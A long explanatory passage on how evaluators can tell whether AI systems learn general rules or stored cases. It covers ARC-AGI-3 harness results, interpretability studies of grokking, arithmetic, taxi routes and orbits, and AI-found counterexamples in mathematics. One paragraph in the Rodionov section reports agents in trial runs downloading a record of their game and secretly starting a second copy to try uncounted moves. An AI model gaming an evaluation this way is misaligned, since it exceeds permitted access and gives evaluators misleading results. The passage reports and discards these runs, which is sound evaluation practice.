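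The two September scores also come from different reasoning settings. Astra got 62.7% at its maximum setting and 99.9% at a lower one. At the maximum setting in both harnesses, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%, a difference of about 36 points.

### The July puzzle

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on a set of puzzle games that ordinary people can learn in minutes, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company's staff looked for the cause of the low score.

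They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model's input still included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 pictures, while some levels take a person hundreds of moves.

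When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. The lower score is less puzzling given that the model had been losing its earlier reasoning. A mathematician who had to start again after every line with only a few notes would also struggle.

How much of the gap the harness explains depends on whether GPT-5.6 Sol is compared with the average human tester, who scored 48% by OpenAI's estimate, or with a score of 100%. The two settings raised the model's score by 25 points, which closed about 70% of its 35-point gap to the average tester but less than a third of its gap to 100%.

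A more elaborate harness closed most of the remaining gap. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for the same model on the same public games. Its harness gives the model a memory system and instructions for building a model of the game, and requires a prediction with every batch of moves.

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games, then tested those harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The organisers concluded that a harness built by people who have seen some of the games measures those people's ingenuity as well as the model's, which gave them reason to keep their own harness plain.

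That is a good objection to harnesses that contain advice about the games, but a weaker one to letting a model keep its own reasoning. Keeping its reasoning gives a model no outside information about any game, and every human player can do the same. The provider adapter therefore seems fairer for a comparison with people. The standard harness lets a model carry its written replies from one move to the next, so a model can still do well if it writes down what it needs. But GPT-5.6 Sol's developers had trained it to rely on private reasoning that stays available, so its low score partly measured how well it took notes.

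The same discovery makes the replay study harder to interpret. If GPT-5.5 lost its reasoning after every move, it would keep returning to questions it had already settled, which is what "failure to compress" describes. ARC Prize had also studied GPT-5.5 in a special mode that prompted it to explain itself, because it didn't reveal its reasoning in ordinary tests. The harness is less likely to explain Opus's failure on ka59, where Opus kept its wrong theory from one level to the next.

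### Why a higher score cost less

More computing usually raises the score, as it did for Poetiq's harness on ARC-AGI-2, but Astra scored lower when it used more computing. The table gives Astra's score and total cost on the semi-private games at four reasoning settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
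| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Every action requires another paid call to the model. A game that takes 500 moves at $1 each costs $500, while one that takes 200 moves at $2 each costs $400. At higher settings, Astra used more reasoning per move but finished in so many fewer moves that the total cost fell. On the standard harness, the cost per game dropped from about $870 at the medium setting to $470 at the maximum.

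This is useful evidence about method, because if a system made progress by trying more moves, its costs would rise with its score. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which would be very hard to do by trial and error.

The reasoning setting hardly mattered with the provider adapter. Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. With reasoning off, the adapter has little private reasoning to preserve, so much of its benefit may come from the fuller game history. In cases solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

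ARC Prize was most struck by Astra's notes. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. This looks like successful compression, since a few lines replace a long series of pictures. The notes are also better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because on the standard harness the model had to play from them.

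A model could still write tidy rules in its notes without using them to choose its moves. An evaluator could test this by editing the notes, for example by swapping the functions of two keys, and checking whether the next moves change to match. Giving the notes to a weaker model would show whether they contain enough to play the game.

Astra's score comes from hidden games, which makes it much stronger evidence than a score on the public ones. But it is a poor guide to how much practice came first. The foundation warns that a developer could train a system on large numbers of computer-generated lookalike games. The action count would not include that practice.

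### Does an agent need a working copy of the game?

If short rules help a system to learn a game, making the system write them out as a program might also help. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent based on this idea. The agent kept a Python program that simulated the game, checked the program against everything it had seen, and regularly simplified it. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58.12% on the public games.

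In earlier trial runs, one agent appears to have downloaded from the web a record of the game it was playing. Another seems to have started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves that weren't counted. Rodionov discarded the results from those versions, cut off general internet access and blocked second copies.

The May agent combined three ideas, so its score couldn't show which of them helped. In a follow-up study, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four agents that add the ideas one at a time:

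- The first agent only has to keep a written description of the game.
- The next must also maintain a program that simulates it.
- Another receives regular prompts to replace special cases in the program with shared rules.
- The last must also replay its past moves through the program and reproduce every recorded picture exactly, cell by cell.

All four agents could write and run code at any time, so the study doesn't compare agents with and without this ability. The table shows their average scores on the 25 public games.

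| Model and reasoning setting | Description only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The choice of model and reasoning setting mattered most. Averaged over the four agents, the score rose from 34% in the top row to 73% in the bottom row. Requiring a program made little difference or lowered the score in three of the four rows. Simplification helped in every row except the top one, where the weakest model may have been simplifying a theory that was still wrong.

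The agent with replay checking came first in all four rows. If the agents were equally good, the chance of that would be one in 256. But the margins are unreliable, because each agent played each game only once per row. In one run with GPT-5.5, the replay-checking agent scored 4.76% on r11l, the game that all ten human testers completed, while the agent with simplification alone scored 100%. A swing that large in one game moves the average by almost four points. The replay-checking agent also started with ready-made templates and tools, so replay may not explain all of its lead. It used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the agent with only a description, with input tokens weighted less than output tokens.

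Rodionov then tried the simplest and most elaborate agents with GPT-5.6 Sol, using slightly updated software. At the maximum setting, both completed all 183 levels. The agent with only a description scored 96.0% and took 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the total of the human baselines. The one with replay checking scored 98.8% and took 7,758 actions, but used more than three times as many tokens. So a strong enough model could do without the extra machinery. The results also illustrate momom2's complaint, since taking 23% fewer actions raised the score by less than three points.

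The main caveat is that the public games came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training data could have included discussions, solutions or recordings of play. ARC Prize has published hundreds of step-by-step human replays, and it also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, a pure lookup table. Rodionov removed the game and benchmark names from everything the agent could see, but a model might still recognise a game from its pictures. Swapping the keys and rearranging the levels would test for this. A system that had memorised the moves would fail, while one that explores first would need about as many actions as before.

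### Schema and the contest systems

*Schema* (2026) describes another harness in which an agent learns a game by writing a program for it. According to its announcement, which forum user westurner quotes, Schema reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When Rodionov's agent had only a written description, it did about as well with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a high score on the public games doesn't show that the program was necessary.

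The same post illustrates two ways of repairing a failed theory with an example from physics. When experiments failed to detect the aether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel, Hendrik Lorentz kept it and added rules to explain the result. Albert Einstein dropped the aether and got a simpler theory. An agent in an unfamiliar game can likewise patch its rules or rethink them. If it keeps patching, as Opus did on ka59, it may never notice that it has misunderstood what the objects are.

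Good record-keeping may account for much of an agent's performance. The software project Strands Agents cites research in which agents stored the history of play in a searchable log and looked up only the parts they needed. These agents matched Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the ARC Prize paper competition with a similar idea, a complete history that the model searches with code.

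All of these are results on public games, usually reported by the developers themselves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) contrasts them with the Kaggle contest, where a system has nine hours in total to play hidden games on one graphics processor without internet access. The paper's own entry scored 16.53% under those conditions. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won with 72.56%. The team's earlier entry, which took the contest's first milestone prize, was a light harness that let the model write code freely. According to ARC Prize's report on that prize, the team found that hand-crafted tools made the results worse.

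Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, a score that isn't directly comparable with Tufa Labs' final result. It uses the same open model as Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 entry. The system takes a short batch of actions to test each idea about a game, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and scripts worth reusing in files that remain available when the model's working memory fills up.

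A list of rejected ideas helps stop the system from reopening settled questions, and short batches limit how many actions it can waste on a wrong theory. The model's parameters don't change in response to the test games, although one of the submitted versions switched after six hours to parameters that Frieder had trained by reinforcement learning. Whatever the system learns about a new game therefore has to be in its files or its working memory. An evaluator can open the files, see when the system first wrote down the right rule, and count how many actions it had used by then.

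## Looking inside the network for a rule or stored cases

An evaluator can read the rules an agent writes in a file, but most of what a network learns in training is stored in its parameters, which are only numbers. Working out what those numbers do takes a lot of effort, though it can help an evaluator choose between explanations when a system's answers fit more than one.

A network computes in layers, each made up of many units called neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives into one output, its *activation*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from the activations, such as the last digit of an answer. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

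To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and see how its answers change. They can *ablate* a part by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. They can also *patch* it by running the network on one question and inserting that part's activation from a run on another question.

Suppose a network adds three-digit numbers, and a researcher thinks one group of neurons handles the carrying. With those neurons switched off, the network should get 478 + 356 wrong but still get 123 + 456 right, because that sum has no carries. Overall accuracy should fall to about 30%, the score a pupil would get by never carrying. Switching off the same number of other neurons should have a different effect. If all of this happens, the results would support the researcher's explanation, because these predictions could easily have been wrong.

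### Grokking

The best-understood case is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a small transformer on about 3,830 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. Tests at that point would have suggested it was a lookup table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

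Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the trained network uses:

1. It places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two numbers with standard identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. A full turn leads back to the same point, so sums above 112 wrap around automatically.
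3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 when c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds up these values over five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the closest wrong answer, which would score 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

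The ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its error much larger. Removing everything except the five made the error 70% smaller, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to look back over the training run. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric method grew steadily while the test score hardly moved. The score jumped only in the next stage, when the network shed its memorised answers. The network therefore contained much of a general rule for thousands of passes before its test score improved much.

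### Why a rule can win

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, or something similar. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) based an explanation of grokking on this in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A network that already gets every training answer right can still lower its error by becoming more confident, but this takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. A *circuit*, a set of parts in a network that together do a job, is more *efficient* if it reaches the same confidence with smaller parameters. Training will strengthen more efficient circuits at the expense of less efficient ones.

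A memorising circuit has to store every training pair, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The answers to 3,830 pairs take about 26,000 bits to store, and each extra pair adds almost seven more. The trigonometric method needs nothing extra for a new pair, so it should be more efficient than memorising above some critical number of training pairs. This comparison resembles Grünwald's description length, but uses the size of the parameters instead of bits. CompressARC's penalty on its parameters serves a similar purpose.

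Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict an effect that nobody had reported. A network that has found the rule should lose it if training continues on a small enough part of the data, because memorising becomes more efficient again. When they tried this, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. The drop came at a sharp threshold in the size of the training set, and the strength of the weight decay did not affect that threshold, as they had predicted.

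They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, just above their estimate of the critical number. At least six were clearly in between, with accuracy that rose late and only partway. One of their examples settled at 83%. That score came from a rule and a set of memorised answers competing inside one network, but an evaluator who saw only the score might think the network had learned a rule and made occasional mistakes in applying it.

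There are two reasons not to apply this explanation directly to language models. It is incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. It also allows only for memorising or one general rule, whereas ordinary arithmetic has many partial shortcuts, such as adding 99 by adding 100 and taking away one.

Even for modular addition, networks don't all learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different circuits.

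### How language models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models do arithmetic: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. The researchers used short questions such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough for the model to read each one as a single token.

To find which parts of the model affected the answer, they replaced one part's activation with its value from a different question, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these questions. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, did most of the computation that produced the answer.

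Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to narrow patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range.

They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on questions that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other questions. The drop was only partial because each answer depends on several patterns. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

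That description seems fair, although looking at single neurons can make a method seem more piecemeal than it is. A neuron in Nanda and colleagues' small network that responds to one frequency would also look like a narrow heuristic, because only the combined neurons form a rule. Better evidence for it is that Llama3-8B needed thousands of neurons for each operation and still got some questions wrong, whereas ten directions in the small network's activations were enough for modular addition.

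How a model splits numbers into tokens may also matter. Column addition works on separate digits, but these models process 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process one digit at a time might work differently. A model that writes out its steps can also carry from column to column in its written output, regardless of how its neurons compute an answer when it doesn't write out steps.

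In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and works out the last digit along another. The second path uses a kind of lookup table, in which one *feature* (a pattern of activation that researchers can interpret) responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. A review of the paper compares this to memorised multiplication tables.

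An estimate within four of the true sum, together with the last digit, leaves only one possible answer. This is the same shortcut as rounding 478 and 356 and then checking the last digit. It is neither school addition nor a table of whole sums. As with Levesque's Book C, finding a table inside the model doesn't settle whether the model has a rule.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. That method gives the same answer as the method Claude actually used, so checking whether a model's answers match its stated rule, as Beger and colleagues did with ConceptARC, would not have revealed the difference.

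### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network can predict well without an accurate picture of what produces the data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi rides on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast", and the networks learned to predict the next turn. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and another on random walks.

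All three nearly always predicted a legal turn, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. But checking only the next move is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with Connect Four on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

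Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow exactly the same continuations. The compression score in the table measures how well a network meets this condition, where 1 is perfect. They also forced random detours on the networks.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Parameters | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns changed |
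|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 99% | 69% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 96% | 52% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 99% | 99% |

The researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it included streets that pointed in impossible directions. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

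That conclusion now looks wrong for the random-walk network. In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* that they had found an accurate map inside the same network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time.

They also showed that the network uses this information. In 200 test cases, they edited the activations to move the taxi's recorded position to a different intersection, one turn away from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the false position in 93% of cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they inserted random intersections instead.

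The errors came from losing track of the taxi's position on the map. The network represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout the ride, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

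A network with a good map of the streets can still lose its place on a long ride, much as it can lose track of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi. This failure and having no map can both put a passenger on a street that doesn't exist, but a developer needs to tell them apart because they have different fixes. A network with a good map needs practice on long rides, while one with no map needs different training data.

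Vafa and colleagues were closer to the truth about the other two networks. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% from the one trained on altered lengths. These networks did contain a working representation of the direction to the destination, which helps to explain how they found good routes without a good map.

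### Planets without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law of gravity. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems other than predicting orbits.

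Their transformer had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is exact). The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. They expected a network that already represented the forces to learn this easily.

The network learned the forces badly. A program that searches for formulas to fit a set of numbers found a different law in each of five samples of the network's predictions. In one of these laws, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and not on distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

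A formula search returns something even when fitting noise, so the strange formulas aren't evidence that the network uses those laws. They do show that its force predictions followed no single law. But a network without Newton's law could still use a compact rule rather than stored cases. Kepler's ellipses, for example, are a compact rule that predicts new orbits well.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how positions were encoded for the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions had no more in common than two distant ones. The trained network had only partly learned which bins lie near each other, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute a force that depends on distance.

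Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. Newton's law needs only the last two positions to predict the next, while fitting an ellipse takes a longer stretch of the orbit.

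This result makes the original failure look much less like a general limit of transformers. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for when they limited the network to a shorter stretch of input. Someone studying an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose.

### Does more scale produce rules or more cases?

These studies suggest that whether a network learns a rule or stores cases depends on what is scaled up. More varied data can make a rule more efficient than storing cases, as it did for modular addition. The taxi networks also support this. Two of them had the same design and 1.5 billion parameters each, but only the one trained on random walks learned a good map. Its training set was also about three times as large, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

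Adding parameters had much less effect. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a random-walk network with the same number of layers but less than a quarter of the width. Its map was about as good, and 96.7% of its rides had no illegal turns, compared with 91.5% for the wider network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped substantially on the taxi task, but widening them barely did. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, wider networks were no better at learning which positions were close together, but using fewer bins made a large difference.

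Larger models can also store more. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites research in which memorisation became more common as language models grew, and other work in which the number of facts a model could hold rose in proportion to its size.

Longer training does not always replace shortcuts with a rule. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals between training steps 23,000 and 143,000 and found no sudden change like grokking. The heuristics in the final model built up gradually, and at every stage they were the main source of its correct answers. Llama3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama3-8B, also relied on heuristics.

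So scale can produce rules, but not reliably. It seems to help most when the data are too varied for shortcuts to work. The largest network in the taxi and orbit studies has 1.5 billion parameters, and the language models whose arithmetic researchers examined date from 2024 or earlier. New games and puzzles therefore provide more direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### The limits of looking inside

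Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network that does a single task. Results on larger models depend more on the researchers' choices. For example, Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic themselves, and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60%. Anthropic says its method for tracing circuits in Claude reveals only part of what happens.

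A probe's accuracy can make a network's map look better than it is. In the network trained on shortest routes, Vafa and colleagues' probe read the taxi's position correctly 91% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues instead counted how many intersections they could read reliably, and got 12.7%. An evaluator should ask what a probe result measures and whether changing the activations also changes the answers.

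Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has since changed his team's aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes an approach in which researchers test their methods on tasks that stand in for safety problems in today's models. One influence was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when it is being evaluated.

Outside evaluators usually can't inspect the inside of a commercial model, but they can ask the developer for internal evidence and test predictions based on it. For example, if a network loses track of its position on long rides far from the destination, it should fail more often on those rides than on equally long ones that stay close to the destination, and anyone who can run the model can check that.

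## Judging AI discoveries in mathematics

When an AI system solves an open problem, an evaluator has only one result to judge and can't compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions. If the problem really was open, the system can't have memorised the answer. To decide whether the result came from brute-force scale, ideas or both, the evaluator has to look at how the system found it and what mathematicians can do with it afterwards.

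### Search with a verifier

Some AI discoveries came from volume by design. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), looked for large *cap sets*. Picture a grid with three positions along each of eight dimensions, which makes 6,561 points. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. FunSearch used this loop:

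1. People wrote a program that considers the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. They left the function that sets the priorities for the system to improve.
2. The system showed a language model some of the best priority functions so far.
3. The model wrote a new one.
4. The system ran it and counted the points in the resulting cap set.
5. It stored the working functions with their scores and went back to step 2.

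FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496. There are 2^6561 possible sets, far too many to try directly. FunSearch instead searched among short programs that generate sets, so it considered only sets with enough pattern to be described compactly. On a related problem, the search produced a program whose solutions had a symmetry, but the researchers had to read the program to notice it. They then used the symmetry to tackle larger cases.

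AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, applies the loop to whole programs and uses stronger models. Its developers reported that it could need only thousands of samples where FunSearch had used millions, so better proposals had replaced much of the sampling. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and improved on the published results in some cases. But people had to turn each problem into a number for the system to optimise, and most open problems require proving a general statement instead.

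Newer models write whole proofs, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify those written in a formal language. It is much harder for outsiders to see how many attempts these models made.

### What to ask about a result

| Question | Suggests volume | Suggests ideas |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts failed? | One success among thousands | Success in a good share of repeated runs |
| How much computing did it take? | Close to the cost of trying every candidate | Far less than that |
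| What is the nearest earlier work? | A published solution, or a routine variation on one | Work that lacks the key step |
| Can an expert state the key step briefly? | No, it is a long list of cases | Yes, in a few sentences |
| Does the step carry over? | It settles only this problem | It settles others too |

A brief key step needs careful interpretation. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could rebuild it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

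2^k + t.

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. That would take about a thousand tries for 10 bits of hints and about a billion for 30 bits.

This resembles Grünwald's description length, but here a short description shows two things. The finished argument isn't a mass of separate cases, and the result was close to what experts already knew. A system might therefore have reached it by trying many combinations of known ideas.

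### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. If its spacing is 1/5, each point away from the edges has 12 others at distance one. Four are in the same row or column, and eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/√65 there are 16. By choosing the spacing well as the grid grows, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

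In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. It constructed sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This advantage appears only at enormous sizes, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10^21. The newsletter Understanding AI drew a small arrangement of a similar kind with 1,345 points. It had 5,916 unit distances, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points. A computer that rearranged points and counted pairs could hardly have discovered the effect.

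Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Steps of length one then include fractions such as (3 + 4i)/5, which comes from factoring 5 as (2 + i)(2 − i). Erdős got more steps by using more primes that factor in this way. OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. Each extra pair of factors multiplies the choices, so the number of unit steps grows very quickly. The points form a pattern in many dimensions, which the construction finally projects onto the plane.

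Most of the ingredients were already in print. Number theorists had long known how to build the towers of number systems used in the proof, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose. Alon and colleagues single out the growing size of the number system as a new ingredient. Sawin explains that it was easy to miss because the natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one number system and take more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever system you pick, so there is no reason to expect from that calculation that a sequence of systems would help.

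OpenAI (2026) reports that the model was general-purpose and that its staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The company didn't give the size of the collection or the number of failures when it announced the result. It reran the model on this problem with different amounts of test-time compute, and the model succeeded about half the time at the highest setting, according to Understanding AI.

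That success rate rules out a lucky guess, but each run contained its own search. Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, read the model's reasoning and found that the model quickly tried a vast range of ideas, mostly for counterexamples. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. This looks like search guided by concepts, with most of the failed attempts inside a single run.

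It is less clear how far the idea applies to other problems. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) disproves another well-known conjecture and cites the unit distance remarks, but the citation alone doesn't show that the disproof relies on the same idea. Sawin also examined two closely related problems, unit distances in three dimensions and the number of different distances in the plane, and found serious obstacles in both.

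### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. You can undo a map *locally* if you can work out the exact input from the output and a rough idea of the input. The conjecture was that if you can undo a polynomial map locally everywhere, you can also undo it globally, from the output alone. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

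The example is easy to check. A map is locally reversible only if its Jacobian determinant is never zero, and here the determinant equals −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so you can't recover the starting point from the output. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) almost immediately confirmed the example with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

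Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, judged that brute force was highly unlikely to find the example. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which must vanish, while a general polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The map consists of three such polynomials, so it has 360 adjustable coefficients, but that is still far too few to make finding the example by chance plausible.

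The count assumes an unguided search. If you multiply the first variable by t and divide the second by t and the third by t², each output is only multiplied by a power of t. A search limited to maps with this symmetry would have 26 coefficients to adjust and at most 36 that must vanish. Algebra software might well handle a problem of that size. Tao's argument is strong evidence against an unguided search, but it doesn't rule out one that started from the right symmetry.

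The idea behind the example is simpler than its formula suggests. In the full explanation on his blog, What's new, Tao starts from the multiplication of polynomials. If someone multiplied a linear polynomial by a quadratic and got (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), you can't tell from the product whether the linear factor was x − 1, x − 2 or x − 3. But if you know it was close to x − 1, you can identify it, even after a slight change to the cubic, because the roots move only slightly. As long as the two factors share no root and their scale is fixed, you can undo multiplication locally but not globally.

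This map has too many variables, so the remaining step is to reduce them to three. Tao shows that one slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

The idea carries over well. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) builds examples in every dimension above two, in which arbitrarily many starting points can lead to the same place. The two-dimensional case remains open. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) reaches a counterexample using only elementary mathematics.

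Much less is known about how Alpöge found the example. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote that this was not at all clear, apart from the use of AI. The University of Chicago mathematician Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, told Fortune (2026) that one could check that the answer was correct, but the report describes mathematicians as left with the "how" and not the "why". An explanation followed within a day, and *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits it to Andy Jiang, who also used AI. The example therefore contains a compact idea, but that doesn't establish that Claude used the idea to find it.

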